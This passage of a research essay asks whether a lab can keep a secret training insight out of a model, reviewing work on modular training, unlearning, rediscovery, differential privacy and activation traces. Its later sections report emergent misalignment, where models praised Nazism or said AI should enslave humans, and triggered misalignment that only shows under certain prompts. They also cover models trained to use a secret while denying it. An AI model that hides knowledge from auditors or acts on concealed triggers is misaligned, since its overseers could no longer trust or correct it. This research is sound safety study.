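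When restricted stories never updated the general weights, the model scored 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on retained topics. When the stories always updated those weights, the scores were 0.89 and 1.04. The first setup separated knowledge better, but the knowledge in its compartments was poorer.

These scores are compute ratios. Roland and colleagues train an ordinary model on all the data and record its loss on each subject throughout. They then find the step at which the ordinary model had the same loss on a subject as the model under test. If the ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps and the tested model's loss on virology matches its loss at step 12,000, the compute ratio is 12,000/20,000 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the two models are equally good on that subject.

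The full comparison on children's stories used four restricted topics and a model with 26 million weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a model on general text, freezes it, then trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each topic. MaxEnt is a removal method that makes a trained model as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
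|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A score of 0.77 on removed topics is reasonable when compared with filtering. Even a model that has never read a story about aliens predicts such stories fairly well, because they share most of their words and grammar with other stories. GRAM came very close to the filtered models on every measure. After MaxEnt, fine-tuning restored almost all of the removed knowledge.

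The 800-million-weight model gave similar results. Roland and colleagues produced five configurations from a single training run, one with all modules off and four with a single module on. On average, these matched five separately trained filtered models, which together took five times as much compute. However, the attempt to restore the removed subjects was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues had used 300 million.

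Four modules allow 16 combinations, and ten would allow 1,024. In principle, this solves the problem Wutschitz and colleagues identified, that ten users could require 1,023 separate models. Virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, although GRAM had never been trained in that configuration. In another test, on children's stories, the team increased the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20. Scores on retained topics stayed at about 0.9, while scores on removed topics rose slightly as topics were added but stayed between roughly 0.65 and 0.74.

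LoRA did as well as GRAM in the 800-million-weight experiment, but its adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once. Roland and colleagues also warn that the small amount of restricted text they used favoured LoRA.

LoRA has an advantage for secrecy that the scores don't reflect. If every label is correct, its general model is never trained on restricted text, so people without an adapter get exactly what a filtered model would give them, which satisfies the influence test. GRAM can only approximate this result, because restricted text helped shape the general weights that everyone uses.

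### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the data in proportion. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for filtering, LoRA and GRAM, while general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. Fine-tuning also recovered less of the removed knowledge in larger models. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general language from virology texts, which it could learn from any text, while a larger model also learns facts specific to virology, which it can't get elsewhere.

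The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. In a blog post about the research, Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A laboratory would care more about the absolute level, because a large research model could fall far behind an unrestricted copy of itself and still be good enough at those subjects to reveal something. The evidence is also thinner for the two largest sizes, which had only one run each. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on the retained subject departed from the trend, which the team attributes to its settings.

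The team also tested GRAM with incomplete labels, using models with 400 million weights and removing the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM let the core and all the modules learn from it. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two methods. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. Absorption therefore seems to work with several modules at once, although Roland and colleagues have not confirmed that it explains the result.

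All of these scores measure how well a model predicts the next token, and a model that predicts well doesn't always perform well on real tasks. Developers also normally train a model further to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would preserve the separation or erode it. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

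### A compartment for every document

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, so it would be impractical for millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a model whose compartments can share neurons. In the main experiment, each layer has 500 backbone neurons, which are always on, and 8,000 others called sinks. Each source of text gets its own random selection of 100 sinks. Two sources share only 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average, so each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles can have its own combination.

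This design doesn't block gradients, so the backbone and an article's sinks both learn from that article. The sinks learn its particular facts sooner because few other articles change them. Once the sinks predict a fact well, little error remains to train the backbone on it. To make the model forget the article, the engineer turns off its sinks.

In a model with 1 billion weights, this removed most facts that appeared in only one article. Facts that appeared in several articles survived, as did facts that a model retrained without the article could infer from others. On average, the results were close to those of the retrained model for all three kinds of fact. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning restored the text no faster than it taught the same text to a model that had never been trained on it.

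The design treats repeated information as general knowledge. This is sensible when a newspaper wants one article removed, but it would fail for the learning-rate rule if each configuration file counted as a separate source. The rule's values appear across a year of files, so the model would store the pattern in the backbone, where everyone could use it. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to assign all the files to one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that removing anything other than a predefined source is an open problem, and that they have not tested how further training affects the separation.

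### From virology to research know-how

All these experiments used restricted text that was easy to identify. Roland and colleagues took virology papers from a biomedical archive and nuclear physics papers mainly from a US government archive, so every document came with a reliable label. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's topic labels, and O'Brien and colleagues could search for technical terms. But a keyword search can't distinguish a learning rate that follows the secret formula from one that an engineer copied from a tutorial.

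The laboratory knows where its files come from, so it could label everything from the team that developed the rule, whatever the files contain. But the values would also appear in other teams' files, in chat messages and in transcripts of the model's own work. Absorption might direct some of this material to the right module if the model had already learned the formula there.

The half-labelled experiment makes that seem possible, but its labels were missing at random. A laboratory would tend to miss the files where the rule is hardest to recognise, which are also the least like the labelled ones. Roland and colleagues list this kind of error, which depends on the text itself, as an open question.

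The test closest to a laboratory's own material used Lisp, which was chosen to represent a specialised or private codebase. GRAM worked about as well on Lisp as on the other subjects. But Lisp has its own syntax, and hardly any of it appeared in the training data outside the restricted text. An AI laboratory's private training code probably uses the same languages as public code and calls many of the same functions, and the secret may be one line in an otherwise ordinary program.

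Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module caused extra errors mainly on a small number of subject-specific tokens. For the learning-rate rule, the corresponding tokens would be digits, which the model also needs for every ordinary run. The researchers accept that if a restricted ability overlaps too much with wanted ones, there may be no method that can separate them cleanly.

Another difficulty is that a laboratory makes discoveries while its models are in training and after they are in use, whereas in the GRAM experiments all the restricted data was available from the start. The laboratory can't reserve weights for an insight nobody has had yet, unless it sets aside spare modules and trains them later, which these experiments did not test. An adapter fits this situation better, because the laboratory can train one on new material without changing the general model. But a new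 adapter will not remove an insight that the general model has already learned from unlabelled files.

Filtering may also work poorly for know-how. O'Brien and colleagues compared their success with other researchers' mixed results in filtering out toxic text. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies. The formula is precise knowledge, but skill in choosing learning rates is less precise, since Ruis and colleagues found that models draw on many documents when they apply a method.

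If the model learned from rewards how to set learning rates, there is no secret text to filter or route. A laboratory could perhaps send the updates from that training to a module, but the experiments here covered only training on text. Neither filtering nor modules help if the laboratory used the rule to train the model itself.

Finally, a model without advanced virology is still useful to most people, who never need it, but a laboratory wants its best training methods in every run. If the module for the learning-rate rule is off for engineers without access, their runs cost a ninth more than necessary. If it is on for everyone, the model writes the rule's values into all configuration files, including those of engineers without access.

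## Can a model work out again what it has been made to forget?

A model that doesn't contain the laboratory's secret can still fail the rediscovery test if it works the secret out from its other knowledge or by running experiments.

### When two facts imply a third

Suppose the research model knows three things about learning rates, with the amount of training text held fixed:

- A: the laboratory trained a model with 1 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.0004, and one with 4 billion at 0.0002.
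- B: the best learning rate follows the pattern *η* = *c* × *N*^−*p*, where *N* is the model's size in billions of weights.
- C: the laboratory's rule is *η* = 0.0004 / √*N*.

The engineers delete C completely, but the model can work it out again from A and B. One earlier model was four times as large as another and had half the learning rate, so 4^−*p* = 1/2 and *p* = 1/2. Putting *N* = 1 into the pattern gives *c* = 0.0004. The model can then use the rule to pick a learning rate of 0.0001 for a model with 16 billion weights. To prevent this, the engineers would also have to delete A, which they need for reproducing old runs, or B, which the model needs for ordinary work.

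Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a deletion "deep" if nobody can deduce the target from what remains. In symbols,

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

where *k* is the target fact, *K* is everything the model knew, *U* is what the removal method took out, and *R* is a set of logical rules. Ω stands for the remaining facts together with everything that the rules can derive from them.

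In their example, the fact to be deleted is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who extracts both facts can infer the deleted one. The engineers must therefore remove either of these facts as well. But the one they choose may also follow from others, such as that Xavier's child is Wyatt, so they must prevent those inferences too. In this data set, deleting a single fact deeply can require more than ten deletions.

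The team fine-tuned four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, using four methods, and scored each attempt on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set of facts that the method removed. Deleting a minimal set blocks every route to deducing the target fact, and the set contains nothing unnecessary. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

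No method averaged 0.8 on both scores in any of the models. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts at a recall of at least 0.8, but any recall below 1 still leaves at least one route open. Removing only the target was easier, and gradient ascent did so without much loss. The models were fine-tuned on these facts, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts are easier to remove than those from a model's original training.

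Many inferences are less certain than those about families. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Someone could also guess who runs a company from records of board meetings and signed decisions, although none of them proves it. The researchers ask an unlearned model about related facts and record its confidence in each one. A stronger language model then judges whether the forgotten fact can still be inferred from them. By this measure, the usual tests overestimate forgetting, and even related facts that the model is unsure about can reveal the forgotten one.

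### Cutting the routes to a fact

Deleting every supporting fact would block the inference but could ruin the model. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, look for the cheapest set of deletions that breaks every route. Their method has three steps:

1. Search: they ask the model what it knows about the subject of the target fact, then about each name that comes up, until a chain of facts reaches the object. They also decode names from the model's intermediate activations that its answers left out.
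2. Select: a language model checks whether each chain supports the target. The team then keeps only the facts that the original model knows with confidence.
3. Sever: an algorithm finds the minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total cost that includes at least one fact from every chain. The cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it.

Suppose a model is meant to forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It could still deduce this from the facts that Arthur is their father or that Molly is their mother. As made-up numbers, let its confidence be 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father and 0.7 that he is Ginny's, and 0.8 and 0.6 for Molly as the mother of each. Deleting all four facts removes a total confidence of 3.0, while deleting only the two about Ginny blocks both deductions and removes 1.3.

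The team tested this on 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels, using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, two open models from 2026. The table gives results for a removal method that treats the forget set as answers to avoid and also trains on retain text. The first score is 1 if every known route is broken and 0 if removal has not weakened any of them. The second is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer did not change.

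| Facts to delete | Qwen: routes broken | Qwen: nearby facts unchanged | Gemma: routes broken | Gemma: nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen with this method, but it left many routes open on Gemma. With plain gradient ascent, deleting all the supporting facts reduced Gemma's scores on both nearby facts and a reasoning test to zero. The task was also harder with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 to 0.73 with 200.

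A cut can break only the routes that someone has found. The search found no valid route to 7 of Gemma's 100 targets, although a separate map of the novels contained routes to all of them. Without decoding names from activations, the search missed 24 targets.

The learning-rate rule would be much harder to keep a model from working out again than a family relationship. If the laboratory has configuration files for runs at 20 different sizes, any two are enough to recover the simplified formula above. There are 190 such pairs, and the engineers would have to delete the learning rates from 19 of the 20 runs to eliminate them all.

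### Rules that no document states

In these studies, someone extracts the remaining facts and combines them. A model can also combine facts during training, without writing down any reasoning. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a known one, and three circles usually meet at a single point.

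Researchers fine-tuned ten models, each on about 25,000 examples covering five unknown places. For one of these, City 50337, no training document gave the real name, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. The models could still often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. On all the questions about the unknown places, the models did better than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

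Another task is closer to the learning-rate rule. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of unnamed functions, such as an input of 19 and an output of 6. When asked what the function computed, the model could sometimes define it, in this case as dividing by 3 and rounding down. Configuration files also pair an input, the model's size, with an output, the learning rate, so a model trained on them might learn to state the rule as well as follow it.

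The models could not do this reliably. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions. Each question also had roughly 5,000 relevant training examples, probably more than a laboratory's files would provide. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers used to compare them. Both models are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about what a current model would miss.

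GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and no written reasoning than it did after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuned models work out the hidden value during training rather than when asked. If so, a laboratory that checks its training documents one at a time won't find the inference in any of them.

### Making models forget famous algorithms

Many research insights require more than combining a few facts. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open models could reinvent 20 well-known algorithms after unlearning them. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct have 4 billion weights each, and Gemma-4-12B has 12 billion. Gemma and Qwen3-4B-Thinking are "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. The team removed one algorithm at a time, leaving the model with the other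 19.

One of the algorithms was Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. At each step, it picks the unvisited point with the shortest known distance from the start and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to its neighbours.

To remove an algorithm, the team first fine-tuned the model on about 3,000 example responses that showed no knowledge of it. They then had the model write 16 answers to each question about the algorithm, and trained it using rewards from another language model, which favored answers that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Some questions named the algorithm, while others described a problem that it solves. The team started each answer with a claim to remember the algorithm, so that the model couldn't earn rewards just by learning to open with a refusal.

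Afterwards, 90% to 96% of the answers to test questions revealed nothing, depending on the model. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the range was 72% to 82%.

The recovery task was a programming problem with a strict limit on running time, meant to rule out slower methods. The model could run code, submit a program, and try again for up to 20 rounds. After each failure, a second copy of the same unlearned model explained what had gone wrong without giving a solution. The team ran 128 attempts for each algorithm at each of three hint levels, and checked accepted programs by hand.

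| Hint level | For Dijkstra's algorithm | For Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply tables of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| None | States the problem and the time limit | States the problem and the time limit |
| General | Says to pick the closest unvisited point and update its neighbours | Says to split the tables into quarters and use fewer than eight multiplications |
| Step by step | Explains each step in order | Writes out all seven multiplications and how to combine them |

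The step-by-step hint contains the whole algorithm, so success with it shows only that the model can turn a description into working code. The general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm also reveals most of the idea, but the one for Strassen's leaves the model to work out the hard part.

### Which algorithms came back

The next table gives the share of successful attempts, followed by the number of algorithms that the model recovered at least once.

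| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% (19) | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% (17) | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% (20) | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any model. Difficulty explains most of this pattern. Zhao and colleagues took difficulty ratings from a programming website, which had them for 18 of the algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier algorithms, but none recovered any of the 6 harder ones. The exception among the easier ones was the Boyer–Moore majority vote, a short method for finding the item that makes up more than half of a list. The models also failed on the two unrated algorithms, one of which was Strassen's.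 Neither Qwen model had solved the Strassen task without hints before unlearning, so only Gemma's failure on it is evidence about forgetting.

General hints brought back five of the nine lost algorithms in at least one model, though usually in only a small share of attempts. Qwen3-4B-Instruct never recovered the Bellman–Ford algorithm (another way of finding shortest routes) without a hint, but did so in 83.6% of attempts with a general one. The other four algorithms, including Strassen's, came back only with step-by-step hints.

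Records of individual attempts show how a model can rebuild a method from related ones. In one attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking submitted the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which was too slow. After the feedback, it worked out that it could scan the remaining points for the closest one, and its next program passed. In another attempt, it kept returning to Bellman–Ford for 20 rounds and finally suggested that the time limit might be a mistake.

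Qwen3-4B-Thinking recovered 10 algorithms whether it had no feedback, its own feedback, or feedback from a stronger model. Feedback did raise the share of successful attempts, from 20.5% without it to 30.1% with the model's own feedback and 36.6% with the stronger model's. The team suggests that success depends heavily on the first idea, so making many fresh attempts may help more than revising one for longer.

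These results are both reassuring and worrying for a laboratory. A small model may never regain a difficult insight by itself, even after more than a hundred attempts. But a few sentences can be enough to restore an easier one, and one line would be enough to restore the learning-rate rule.

### What the recovery rates can tell us

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent the algorithms, because unlearning often leaves some knowledge in the weights that can help a model succeed. For example, if a model solves a task in 30 of 100 attempts and leftover knowledge accounts for 10 of those successes, a model that had never seen the algorithm would succeed only 20 times.

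Gemma-4-12B showed evidence of such leftovers. After unlearning, it solved the Dijkstra tasks in 88.3% of attempts, up from 52.3% before, and about a quarter of its answers to test questions still revealed the algorithm.

The bound is only approximate because unlearning can also make a model worse at inventing things. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2% to 68.0% after unlearning. The reward may also have discouraged the specific kind of reasoning that the recovery task later required. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge was instructed to withhold the reward from any answer that correctly stated the central mechanism, even if the model had derived it afresh.

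In their defence, the researchers kept the programming tasks out of the unlearning data and found that detailed hints restored much of the models' performance, which shows that the models could still write the code. But a model that had learned to avoid deriving an idea might still follow written instructions, so this result doesn't rule out learned avoidance. A model trained without the algorithm would be a cleaner test, which the researchers leave to future work.

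They also tried a simpler intervention that leaves the weights unchanged and stops the model from writing the names of algorithms. Across four thinking models, including two with 27 and 31 billion weights, this lowered the recovery rate by an average of 23.2 percentage points. The models seem to use the names to retrieve stored knowledge. They still recovered 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, but their knowledge was intact, so this is weak evidence that they can invent algorithms.

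Zhao and colleagues conclude that current language model systems have limited ability to make foundational innovations. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they applied unlearning only to models with 4 to 12 billion weights, and they acknowledge that larger ones may behave differently. They also cite FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, systems that use language models to search for new algorithms and have beaten the best human-designed methods on selected tasks. A laboratory's research model could be much larger than these 4 to 12 billion weight models and have far more time and computing power to test ideas.

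### Rediscovery after perfect deletion

Even if the laboratory perfectly deletes the rule and every old learning rate that could help reconstruct it, the research model can still run experiments. It could try five learning rates at each of three small model sizes, keep the best one for each size, and fit a curve through the results. Those 15 runs would produce new versions of the deleted facts. Wang and colleagues' minimum cut can't prevent this, because it only breaks routes through knowledge the model already has.

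A filtered model could run the same experiments, so even perfect deletion only delays rediscovery. If the experiments take a week, deletion protects the rule for about a week and makes a user without access pay for 15 small runs. Deletion is more useful for an insight that takes years of work to find, or one whose value is apparent only in very large runs, which few people can afford to repeat.

Small disclosures can shorten the delay. Even the prompts without hints in Zhao and colleagues' experiment told the models that a fast enough method existed. The prompt for Strassen's algorithm required a running time proportional to *n*^(log₂ 7), from which an expert could infer that the method splits each table into quarters and uses seven multiplications instead of eight. Similarly, an engineer who mentions that the laboratory saved a tenth of its compute by changing only the learning rate reveals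 where to look and how much improvement to expect.

If the rule later appears in a configuration file written for someone without access, a reader can't tell from the file whether the model remembered the rule or worked it out again. A reader might be able to tell from a complete log of the model's experiments, but not if the model worked the rule out from published papers.

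## Does a learned insight affect outputs that have nothing to do with it?

Most of a research model's work has little to do with learning rates. An engineer without access to the rule may ask the model to summarise a meeting or fix a program that draws charts. The laboratory would like to treat the answers to such requests as free of secrets. Under the influence test, it can do so only if the research model gives every possible answer with the same probability as the filtered model would.

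A single answer therefore cannot show that a model fails the test. Suppose the filtered model uses the word "schedule" in 1.0% of its meeting summaries and the research model uses it in 1.1%. A tester would need about 160,000 summaries from each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and would have to know which word to count. The laboratory also usually has no filtered model for comparison. It would be better off with a guarantee that follows from how it trained the model.

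### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy provides a guarantee of this kind, although it allows a limited difference between the two models. *Differentially Private Distributed Learning for Language Modeling Tasks* (2017) applies the definition to language models. It compares two data sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one unit, such as one document. A training procedure *A* satisfies (*ε*, *δ*)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *R* of possible models,

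Pr[*A*(*D*) in *R*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*A*(*D*′) in *R*] + *δ*

To achieve this, engineers typically limit how far any one example can shift the weights in a training step and add random noise to each update. Because the bound applies to the weights, it applies to anything the model later writes, on any subject. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) uses a person rather than a document as the unit, since one person may contribute thousands of examples.

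Suppose the laboratory trains its model with *ε* = 0.1 per document and *δ* = 0. Since *e*^0.1 is about 1.105, adding one document can raise the probability of any answer by at most 10.5%. If the model would have used "schedule" in 1.0% of its summaries without the document, it will use the word in at most 1.105% of them with it.

But the rule appears in 200 configuration files. If the laboratory took them out one at a time, each removal could change a probability by a factor of up to 1.105, so removing all of them could change it by a factor of

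*e*^(200 × 0.1) = *e*^20 ≈ 485,000,000

In general, the bound for *k* documents together is the bound for one document with *ε* multiplied by *k*. *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) credits this bound to Dwork and Roth and applies it in reverse, dividing *ε* by *s* to protect someone who wrote *s* sentences. With a factor of 485 million, the guarantee would still hold if the research model always gave an answer that the filtered model would give once in 485 million attempts, so the research model could have learned the rule completely. For an *ε* of 0.1 on all 200 files together, the laboratory would need an *ε* of 0.0005 per document, which requires far more noise.

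The laboratory could instead count the 200 files as a single unit, but then it would have to find them all, which is the same problem as choosing a forget set. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) makes a similar objection about personal secrets. Differential privacy needs a clear boundary around each secret, but private information can be spread across several people's writing. The guarantee gets weaker with every additional document that mentions a secret, even though the secret needs just as much protection when more people know it.

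Differential privacy also reduces performance. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents a model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. It performs worse than models trained without differential privacy. A strong guarantee for all 200 files would prevent the model from learning the rule at all, so the engineers with access would gain nothing from having the files in the training data.

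Without a useful guarantee, the laboratory has to rely on experiments, and these bear on three separate claims:

- Training on an insight changes the model's activations on unrelated text.
- It changes what the model writes about unrelated subjects.
- Someone who sees only that writing can recover the insight.

The laboratory could tolerate a change in activations that hardly affects the model's answers, or the model using the word "schedule" slightly more often. It would lose its secret only if a reader could work out the formula from the meeting summaries.

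### Traces in the activations

There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes activations on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned versions of seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game of giving hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats.

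The method compares each model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and save the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences at each position.
3. Translate the average difference into words, for instance by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word and recording what comes out.
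4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests.

Both versions process the same text, so much of what depends on the text's subject cancels out. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the 20 most likely tokens from the third step were relevant to the fine-tuning data. In the fourth step, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

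Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, without any hint of the subject, and asked it to describe what each model had been trained to do. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required details such as the specific false facts. For comparison, other agents could only chat with the models.

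| What the agent had | Prompts it could try | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With activation differences, the agent was more than twice as good as the chat-only agent at naming the broad objective and about 30 times better at naming the details. The second ratio is so large partly because the chat-only agent almost never got the details right.

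The researchers suspect overfitting. All the fine-tuning documents for a model shared a subject, so the model could reduce its error by favouring that subject on any text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along the trace with the original model's values. Loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tested. In two of them, loss on ordinary text fell. Loss depends on the probabilities a model gives to the next tokens, so the trace had been affecting those two models' predictions about unrelated text, if only slightly.

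Mixing in ordinary documents removed most of the trace. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding just 4,000 ordinary ones made a large difference, and after adding 40,000, the agents no longer averaged a grade above 2. But the mixing sometimes interfered with learning. In the smallest Llama model, the first 4,000 ordinary documents reduced the trace to the level of the untuned model, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

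Minder and colleagues say they cannot be sure that mixing solves every problem, and a later method supports their caution. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions' scores for possible next tokens instead of their activations. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio tested, including two ordinary documents per fine-tuning document.

If the laboratory's 200 files were scattered through the research model's original training data, they would probably leave a much weaker trace than these experiments suggest. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on the compartment's files alone would be much more like the narrow training Minder and colleagues studied. A thief with the weights of both the original model and the copy might learn that the secret is about learning rates. Extracting the formula would be harder, since the agent found broad subjects far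 more often than details.

### Changes in what the model writes

A single new fact can turn up in answers where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one per experiment. After a model was trained on a text with the claim that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, it also used "vermilion" to describe sand, polluted water and human skin.

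They call this priming and measure it as

priming = average over test prompts of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before)

A score of 1 means no change. If the probability of "vermilion" rose from 0.0001 to 0.002 on every prompt, the score would be 20. The test prompts shared the keyword's theme, which for "vermilion" is colours. The effect was much weaker but still present on prompts about other themes, such as jobs or countries.

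Surprising texts caused more priming. The keyword tended to spread to other prompts if the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training, and spread very little otherwise. An unusual constant in the laboratory's formula would count as surprising, while a common learning rate such as 0.0002 might not. Sun and colleagues reduced priming by 50–95% with two changes to training, one of which discards the largest updates to the weights. They trained their models on the same text in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of only eight examples, so a fact that appears occasionally in a large training run would probably spread less.

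Narrow training can also change a model's general conduct. A model is misaligned when it behaves in harmful ways that its developers did not intend, and emergent misalignment is misalignment that spreads from a narrow task to unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of the original experiment in *Nature*, titled *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

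The model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as expected. But it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. With GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%.

The effect did not appear in two control experiments, one that trained on secure code and one that trained on the same insecure code but with the user asking for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as their content. This makes emergent misalignment weaker evidence about research insights. Nobody's character can be inferred from their use of a learning rate formula, so training on one is less likely to change the model's general behavior.

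How widely the effect spreads depends on how researchers measure it. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and tested them with 3,202 questions on eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the same field as the training data. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in misalignment, which supports the view that the bad answers cause the change. However, models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong, so a single rate is a poor measure of what training has changed.

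In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and normal behaviour. The paper concludes that the phenomenon is more brittle than earlier work implied.

Diluting the harmful data can hide the effect without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding tasks, the rate rose to 25.0%. It was still 22.3%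 for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%.

The trigger can also be a topic. After training on recipes, one in five of which was for a poisonous fish dish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for teaching, one of the original controls, became misaligned when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

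*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared how narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions. The two sets of shifts overlapped to a moderate or high degree, which may partly explain why what the model learned from the training prompts carries over to the unrelated questions.

This makes the influence test harder to run. A laboratory might compare thousands of meeting summaries and find no sign of the rule, but the rule could still affect answers when the prompt resembles the files that contained it. For instance, someone might ask for a railway timetable in the format of a configuration file, which would resemble those files even though the subject is unrelated to learning rates.

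### Recovering the insight from unrelated text

Recovering a secret from a model takes more than evidence that its writing has changed. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* studied models that use a secret but deny knowing it, and found that an auditing program could often identify the secret from what the models wrote or with help from their activations. The team mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data because, without it, traces in the activations made some models' secrets unrealistically easy to find. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turns the difference in activations before and after fine-tuning into sentences, and reports that this also succeeded with most of the word-guessing models it tested.

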